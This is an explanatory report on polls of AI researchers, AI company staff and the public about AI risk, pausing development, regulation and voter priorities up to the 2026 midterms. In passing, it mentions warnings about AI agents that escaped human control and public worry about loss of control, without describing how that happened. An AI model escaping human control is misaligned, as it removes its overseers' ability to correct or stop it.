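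The 3% is compatible with the earlier survey. A researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. The 2023 survey measured how likely researchers thought a disaster was, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured something closer to which risks were most on researchers' minds. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and 2% named advanced AI such as superintelligence. Some of those people may have had the same disaster in mind.

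O'Donovan and colleagues found much the same split as Pew on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought they did, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But when the two groups chose harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

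No newer survey has replaced the 2023 figures. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not yet released the results when it published its *FAQ* in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still compared AI models' estimates with researchers' answers from 2023. Those answers predate most of the AI systems people now argue about, and researchers may well have changed their minds.

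The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group the institute surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. The median expert also gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI advances rapidly, and 2% if it advances slowly.

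The experts in this panel were more pessimistic than the public about serious accidents and attacks, although experts in other surveys were more optimistic about AI overall. One likely reason is that experts expect AI to become powerful sooner. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median was 2037. Someone who expects AI to have large effects can consistently expect both more cures and more disasters.

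A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, supports this explanation. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The German results fit less well, because the public there thought the destruction of humanity was more likely than the experts did. Perhaps people express unease on a rating scale but become more cautious when they have to write down a probability.

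### Staff of the leading AI companies

The largest public statement by AI company staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. The Decoder notes that the letter asked only for the ability to slow development if needed, not for a stop or a pause. Support for it therefore can't be compared directly with the polls on a pause. Many news reports overstated the request by describing it as a call for a slowdown.

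SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The total passed 1,200 by the next day (Fortune, 2026) and reached 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter is strong evidence that concern about the speed of AI development reaches the top of these companies. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who signed was sincere. He was rejecting the charge, often made by critics, that such statements are hype or an attempt to get rules that suit the big companies.

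Even if every signature on a staff letter is sincere, the signatures don't show what share of staff agree. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 500 sign a letter. Support inside the company could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, because the other 4,500 might disagree, might not have seen the letter, or might agree but dislike signing letters. A pollster could estimate the share by asking a random sample of the 5,000, which would also count people who disagree.

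The number of signatures from each company also wasn't proportional to its size. A copy of the first day's list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic supplied nearly half the signatures, although Google employs far more people. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or the letter may have spread faster among them.

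Employers also influenced the decision to sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company helped to shape the wording. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore not defying the company, and some people may have found it easier to sign a letter their bosses supported than to refuse. The signatories also agreed on little beyond the text.

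A self-selected group can hold unrepresentative views. Before a public event at Harvard on the risks of AI, audience members answered nearly the same extinction question that the researchers had answered in 2023. Their median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

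The same caution applies to individual employees who speak out on X. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger knows far more about the subject than most people, but he is not a typical employee because he has made a career of preventing AI disasters.

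Pew's survey gives a rough idea of what less prominent industry experts think. Among experts at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities. However, the industry experts came from companies of all kinds, and few of them may have worked at the leading AI laboratories.

### What explains the gaps?

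Daily use of AI could be one reason technologists and the public see AI risk differently. For Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss and 46% were worried that people would become unable to think for themselves, compared with 70% and 62% of those who didn't use AI at all. The 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public as a whole about all 20 harms on the survey's list, but they were about as likely to want the government involved (74%, compared with 71% of the public).

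That closely matches the pattern among Pew's experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but just as keen on regulation. It's less clear that using AI makes people less afraid. The heaviest users were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, and nearly two thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. People who like new technology may start using AI sooner. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people using AI, says the difference in worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they start using AI.

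Sex explains a small part of the gap between experts and the public. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts thought AI would be good for the country. The figure for all experts was 56%, so about three quarters of those who answered must have been men. If half had been women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, still 33 points above the public's 17%. Female experts were also more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

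Sex made even less difference to fear of extinction. In YouGov's survey, 40% of men and 41% of women were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

Income had little effect on that fear either. Concern was 43% among people with family incomes under $50,000 and 41% among those with $100,000 or more. The richer group was more likely to say AI had been good for society, at 37% compared with 29% of the poorer group. But a bracket that starts at $100,000 is a poor guide to the views of AI company staff, some of whom own shares worth millions. Money could influence their views much more. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at the leading companies off the record and found that some wanted a financial stake in the future because they expected AI to cause huge disruption. Others believed that AI would eventually bring abundance, or that someone would build it anyway.

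Sun's interviews also suggest that social pressure affects what technologists say. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026), she describes "doomer", a mocking name for people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe, as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, one that suggests someone who would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. Yet nearly everyone she interviewed was worried about what would happen to ordinary young people, and most of the people she knew in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years. They were much gloomier than Pew's experts, only 39% of whom expected fewer jobs over 20 years. This may be because Sun didn't choose her interviewees at random and spoke to them more recently, but people may also be franker in private.

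Technologists were no less concerned than other people in YouGov's anonymous survey, which suggests that the stigma doesn't make them less afraid. It probably has more effect on what people say under their own names, including on X, though that effect may depend on who else is speaking. On the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 employees signed by name, alongside their own chief executives and chief scientists, and 267 chose to stay anonymous.

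## What does the public want done about AI development?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but far fewer would stop it when a pollster also offers a milder option. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between September 24 and 28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% answered "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans.

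Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, gave Americans four options for what AI companies in the country should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 47% said they should slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

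### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac's "stop" option is what campaigners call a pause, because it would end once a condition was met. Other pollsters have found about twice as much support for a pause when they asked about it on its own. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 open letter, found that 64% of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology is safe. Verasight found 67% support for a pause in the same year.

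In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligent AI completely. Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds agreed with the proposal. Respondents had no way to support only the halt or only the ban.

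A third approach is to make people choose between caution and something else. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that offered a choice between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Axios Harris poll, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress is slower. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls voters about AI, compared mandatory safety standards with several other policies. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says respondents preferred the standards every time.

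| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **A pause alone** | | |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% support |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% support |
| Verasight, 2025 | A pause | 67% support |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause until there are safety rules, plus a ban on superintelligence | More than two thirds agree |
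| **Degrees of speed** | | |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| **Caution against an alternative** | | |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
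| Axios Harris, 2025 | Getting AI right even if slower, or rapid advancement | 77%, 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or one of several alternatives | Standards preferred to every alternative |

Comparing the Future of Life Institute's 64% with Quinnipiac's 30% suggests that more than half the people who say yes to a pause would prefer something less drastic. The comparison is rough because the polls were about a year apart and used different samples. But Quinnipiac found less than half as much support even though its question should have made stopping more attractive, since it required only that a system's safety be evaluated, not proven.

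The institute's own survey had similar results. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. Some of them may want a pause first and slow development later, while others probably just want AI development to slow down and will support any policy that would do that.

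A campaigner on X can therefore truthfully post that two thirds of Americans support a pause, and an opponent can truthfully reply that most Americans don't want to stop AI. It is safer than either to say that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, because 77% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll wanted to stop or slow it, and no result in the table contradicts the claim.

The two-way questions are weaker evidence than their large majorities suggest. Few people will say they are against being careful or getting things right, and someone who thinks the current pace is fine might well call it careful. Fox News did at least include the other side's best argument by mentioning China, and respondents still chose caution by about four to one.

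### Support for regulation

Americans agree more about safety rules than about speed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% opposed this. That is unusually strong evidence of support for a policy, because the question included a tradeoff. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

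Most people also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a June and July 2026 survey of a probability panel of 1,320 adults. In it, 68% said the government had done too little, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The share saying too little differed only modestly by AI use, from 63% among people who had used it many times in the past month to 71% among those who hadn't used it at all.

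Yet many of the same people doubt that the government would regulate well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% doubted that companies would develop and use it responsibly. This distrust could lead some people to prefer a pause to regulation, since a pause may look simpler to enforce, or to doubt that either would work. The polls don't measure either effect.

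### How many people fear extinction?

Measures of concern about extinction vary even more than support for a pause. The highest figure below is 73% and the lowest is 4%.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
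| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, out of a list | 4% |

The same person can honestly give all of these answers. A homeowner can be somewhat concerned about fire, think a fire is unlikely in the next ten years, and name burglary as the most likely disaster. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and about something that "could potentially" happen, which is easy to accept. Rethink Priorities asked people to judge how likely the danger was and then to compare it with others such as nuclear war.

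YouGov's figure, from the survey that also compared technology workers with other citizens, is lower than Quinnipiac's. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording, because YouGov asked about technology *causing* the end of the human race and didn't mention AI. Timing may also have contributed, since Quinnipiac polled after a summer of warnings about AI agents that escaped human control. But the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September, so a sudden 30-point jump in fear of extinction is less plausible.

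The 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to serious fear than the 73%. Even the 38% figure is hard to interpret, since the question didn't ask how likely respondents thought the threat was. Anyone quoting a figure for how many Americans "fear extinction" should quote the question with it.

### Who pays for the polls?

Several of these polls come from groups that want AI companies to slow down or face stricter rules, which could bias the results. Compared with other polls, though, their numbers don't look badly inflated on these questions. The Future of Life Institute found 64% support for a pause, while Verasight found 67%. The AI Policy Institute found that voters want mandatory standards, and Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found 86% support for a similar policy. The Verasight comparison is limited evidence because its survey found far more X users than Pew did, so it may overrepresent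 people who spend a lot of time online.

The AI Policy Institute also publishes enough detail to judge the quality of its sample. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted through web panels on June 10 and 11, with weighting that took account of whether people passed attention checks. The margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with about 3 for a simple random sample of that size. Weighting usually makes a sample less precise, and by the rule of thumb given earlier, this one was about as precise as a random sample of 570 people, which is still enough to detect a large majority.

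Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and which answers make the headline. A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) compiles polls in favor of AI regulation, including a finding that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. But when Annenberg asked in February and March which level of government should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states, a ratio of more than three to one in the opposite direction.

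The two questions differ, since a voter may trust their state more and still think a national problem needs a national law. But Congress was debating whether to stop states from making their own AI laws, and a reader who saw only one of these polls would misjudge how settled public opinion was. A third of Annenberg's respondents weren't sure.

Party differences also depend on the question. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too fast, but similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize human control. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is fair for the questions it asked about safety standards and control, where the parties agree, but misleading for others.

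### Agreeable respondents and unsettled opinions

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads to them, which researchers call acquiescence. This could inflate support for a pause in any poll that simply asks people whether they support one. A pollster could measure the effect by asking half the sample whether companies should pause and the other half whether they should carry on. If 65% of the first half and 50% of the second said yes, acquiescence would have to explain some of the support, because the two figures add up to more than 100%.

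University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) offers a partial check on whether people agree with any statement they are shown, because Americans responded to both hopeful and gloomy statements about the use of AI in science and technology. About 70% at least somewhat agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Many people must have agreed with both if they saw both, but the two are compatible. Responses to two nearly opposite statements are more telling, with 45% agreeing that AI would make life better for the average person and 35% agreeing that it would make life worse. If most people agreed with everything, both statements would have won a majority.

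Acquiescence also can't explain the answers to questions that don't ask people to agree with a statement. AP-NORC asked people to choose among "too fast," "too slow" and "about right," and Quinnipiac offered four policies to choose from. Acquiescence may add some points to the 64% and 67% for a pause, but the majority for a slower pace doesn't depend on it.

A bigger concern is that many people haven't thought much about AI. In March 2026, 34% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" about it, and 19% said they knew hardly anything. Poll results show this lack of knowledge only if pollsters let people say they don't know.

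Pew's February survey asked nearly the same question about speed as AP-NORC but reported a "not sure" group:

| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% or none |

The share who said "too fast" was almost identical. If public opinion didn't change much between the polls, people who are unsure mostly choose "about right" or even "too slow" when they have to pick. Polls without a "not sure" option would then overstate satisfaction with the current pace more than they overstate alarm, and real support for faster development would be closer to 2% than to 8%.

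More people are undecided on other questions. When Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, 20% were unsure, even though the question gave examples such as biological weapons and blackmail. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 estimate, 25% of adults opposed a pause, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with other wordings that spring, and Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure of 51%. A swing of up to ten points from wording alone is about what one would expect if roughly a quarter of the public had no firm view.

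Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, which shows how stable individuals' opinions are. The correlation between their two answers on AI's likely effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 means the first answer perfectly predicted the second and 0 means it didn't help predict it. The correlation for how often people used AI was 0.66. Opinions about AI's impact were therefore about as stable as people's reports of their own habits, so most respondents can't have been answering at random. The same test would be useful for support for a pause, which is a less familiar idea.

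### Has support grown since 2023?

The polls on a pause can't show whether support has grown, because each pollster asked a different question. Support was 51% in 2023, 64% and 67% in 2025, and more than two thirds in 2026, but Rethink Priorities found a difference of up to ten points between wordings in a single spring.

Pew has asked one broader question often enough to show a trend. Respondents say whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults.

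| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, then hardly changed for three years. Two thirds of the increase matches a fall in the share of people with mixed feelings, and one third matches a fall in the share who were mostly excited. Rethink Priorities polled during the rise, so its 51% may reflect opinions that were still changing.

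Other repeated questions since then show small changes or none. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, while the share who doubted companies stayed at 59%. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. In Annenberg's two surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which could easily be chance.

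Opinions about AI can still change quickly on local issues. Between the same two Annenberg surveys, taken four months apart, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It rose among both Republicans and Democrats, and the change is far too large to be explained by sampling error. People's expectations of AI's overall effect on the country didn't become more negative over the same period.

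### Party, age and sex

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want AI restrained. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government has done too little to regulate AI. That 22-point gap, the same size as the one AP-NORC found on the speed of AI development, is modest for American politics, and majorities of both parties agree. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarization striking when the parties are so divided on almost everything else.

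Agreement between the parties on whether to regulate AI may not last. In 2024, Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats of the government's ability to regulate AI, by 70% to 54% in Pew's survey. By 2026, with a Republican president, Democrats were more skeptical, by 74% to 61%. Opinions about who should regulate AI already depend partly on who is in office, and opinions about whether to regulate it could come to as well.

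Competition with China divides the parties more clearly. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. This disagreement would bear directly on a pause that only American companies observed. Most polls on a pause don't specify whether other countries would join, so they probably provide little evidence about support for a unilateral one.

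Younger adults tend to be more worried about AI than older ones. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. But Annenberg found no steady pattern by age in views on regulation. In the youngest group, 74% said the government had done too little, as did 70% of the oldest.

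More than half of people 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. Perhaps some older people want stricter rules, but not if that means falling behind China, whereas younger people are more willing to stop competing.

Women are more negative than men about AI's effects over the next 20 years, as Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) shows. Fewer women than men (36% versus 50%) call American leadership in AI extremely or very important. But as described earlier, YouGov found no real difference between the sexes in fear that technology will end the human race.

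### Britain and other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries, so American polls are a poor guide to the rest of the world. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. The most worried countries included the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea.

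The British public is less anxious about AI than the American public but seems just as keen on safety rules. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release. Nearly the same share supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's US poll. A smaller majority of the British adults, 60%, favored a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI chose the questions, and neither mentioned any drawbacks, so support would probably be lower in a political fight.

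Research from organizations that don't campaign for a ban supports the general finding. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed more than 3,500 people in the United Kingdom for a report published in 2025. Of these, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey about two years earlier. This is one of the few repeated survey questions on regulation in any country to show a clear increase.

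### Compared with what people see on X

People who want AI to develop faster are easy to find on X. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as quickly as possible, often put "e/acc" in their profile names. Their disagreement with people who want to slow AI down is one of the main debates that Anthis and colleagues mapped. A reader could easily conclude that the country is evenly split.

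People who think AI is moving too fast outnumber those who think it is moving too slowly by eight to one in AP-NORC's survey and by about thirty to one in Pew's. Support for speed reaches about 20% only when polls offer a single alternative and don't let people answer that the current pace is fine.

Even 2% to 8% of American adults is roughly 5 to 21 million people. If they are as common among X's users as in the population, about 1 to 4 million of them use the site, which is more than enough to fill anyone's feed.

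If posts on X make support for faster AI development look common, the likely reasons are who chooses to post about AI and whose posts spread. The makeup of X's users doesn't explain it. Men are overrepresented on X and are keener than women on American leadership in AI, but reweighting Pew's results to match the share of men on X only raises the proportion who call that leadership extremely or very important from 43% to about 44%. Matching the ages of X's users instead lowers it to about 38%, because many of them are young and younger people are less likely to call it important. Party makes little difference either, since Republicans and Democrats are now about equally likely to use the site. Based on these demographics, the average American X user should be no keener on American leadership in AI than other Americans.

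## How much does the public care, and about which harms?

Many Americans who tell pollsters that AI could end humanity don't treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

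By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 of 27) and 5% of everyone else (4 of 73). The published figures are whole numbers, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, expecting AI to end humanity seems to make little difference to how people rank it as an issue.

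Saying that the public doesn't care would be an overstatement. A voter could care about AI but rank it third, after rent and healthcare, or think that no politician can do anything about it. Others may expect AI to cause extinction, but only in the distant future. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, far fewer people thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years than within 50.

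Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared AI to abortion, because polls before the Supreme Court's 2022 decision gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans. If that comparison holds, current rankings do little to predict how voters would react to an AI disaster.

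### What voters ranked first in the 2026 midterms

AI also came near the bottom of voters' priorities in the months before the November 3, 2026 midterms. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% called it the biggest issue facing the country and 3% the second biggest, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, fewer than 4% named AI. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's ranking just before the election.

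Polls taken around election day seem to contradict each other. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election. He said AI came last among the issues that drove their vote, at 1%. But in the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares that result with several others.

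| Poll, 2026 | What voters said about AI or data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |
| Echelon Insights, June | AI is one of the country's two biggest issues | 4% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers are the most important issue in my vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, November | AI drove my vote | 1% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centers were crucial to my vote | About 25% |
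| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

The low figures come from questions where voters had to choose between issues, and the high ones from questions where they could call any number of issues important. In the same NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said so of the cost of living, so 56% was low by comparison.

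A survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much question wording can matter. TrueDot asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and may prefer to hear that voters don't mind data centers, but its sponsorship can't easily explain a 24-point gap between random halves of the same sample. The first wording probably encourages people to report some influence, and the second makes it easy to say there was none.

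Just before the election, commenters on X argued that AI data centers hardly mattered as an issue, citing an NBC poll in which 3% named them as the most important one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) replied that 3% was still far more than in 2024, when practically nobody would have given that answer. Both points are fair, since an issue can grow quickly and still decide few votes.

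Anyone whose feed on X is mostly about AI would badly overestimate how high voters rank it as an issue. But voters can rank AI low and still support strict rules. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator could reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular but wouldn't win many votes.

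### Which harms people name

People seldom start with extinction when they describe their feelings about AI. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April, first asking how they felt about AI. The pollster classed a third of the responses as "concerned but mixed", and the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said, unprompted, that even the companies building AI don't seem to feel in control of it, which is close to what campaigners mean by loss of control.

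With an open question like this, people can't simply agree with a frightening statement that a pollster reads out. But they mention whatever they have heard about lately, so some who would be alarmed about extinction if asked about it may not think of it.

People also express concern about everyday harms when asked about them directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. As in the American polls, respondents ranked AI itself low among important problems, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

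Many workers worry about their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Half of employed Democrats were worried, compared with 32% of Republicans.

Technologists on X often argue about extinction, superintelligence, and whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The studies of AI posts described earlier didn't measure how much of their posting concerns these subjects. But technologists in general may not be so different from the public. Only 3% of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their biggest worry. If extinction takes up a larger share of the argument on X, it's probably because the people who care most about it post the most and attract the most attention.

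### Which harms move people to act

People may care about a harm without signing a petition about it. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, sought funding for experiments on what moves people to act in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The proposal budgeted for about 1,600 participants, with eight groups in each country's study, but the trial that the organization ran in Britain in March 2026 had 3,467. Participants, all adults, read about a harm from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers assigned the readings at random, so differences between groups should come from the reading and not from who was in them. They also registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the flattering results.

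The results went onto an index with a maximum of 100:

| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The order of the harms is more informative than these scores, which can't be percentages of people because no text persuades everybody. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act on it, or that in practice it moved people only a seventh as much as the environment did. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, although it takes little effort in the middle of a survey.

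The British trial also suggests that the harms people worry about most aren't always the ones that get them to act. In the five-country survey, slightly more people worried about relationships than about jobs, but in the trial, the risk to jobs was much more effective at getting people to act.

Existential risk also came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Jobs came first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

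This method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly. But it only compares messages with one another. One message would come last even if all 18 persuaded people to write to their representative, so the results don't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that messages about existential risk fail to mobilize the public. The American test also left out environmental damage, the harm that did best in Britain.

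Why does extinction do so badly? Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons:

- **Fear of death:** People get defensive when something reminds them that they will die, and they dismiss the message.
- **Exponential growth:** Most people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal experience:** People engage more easily with dangers that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

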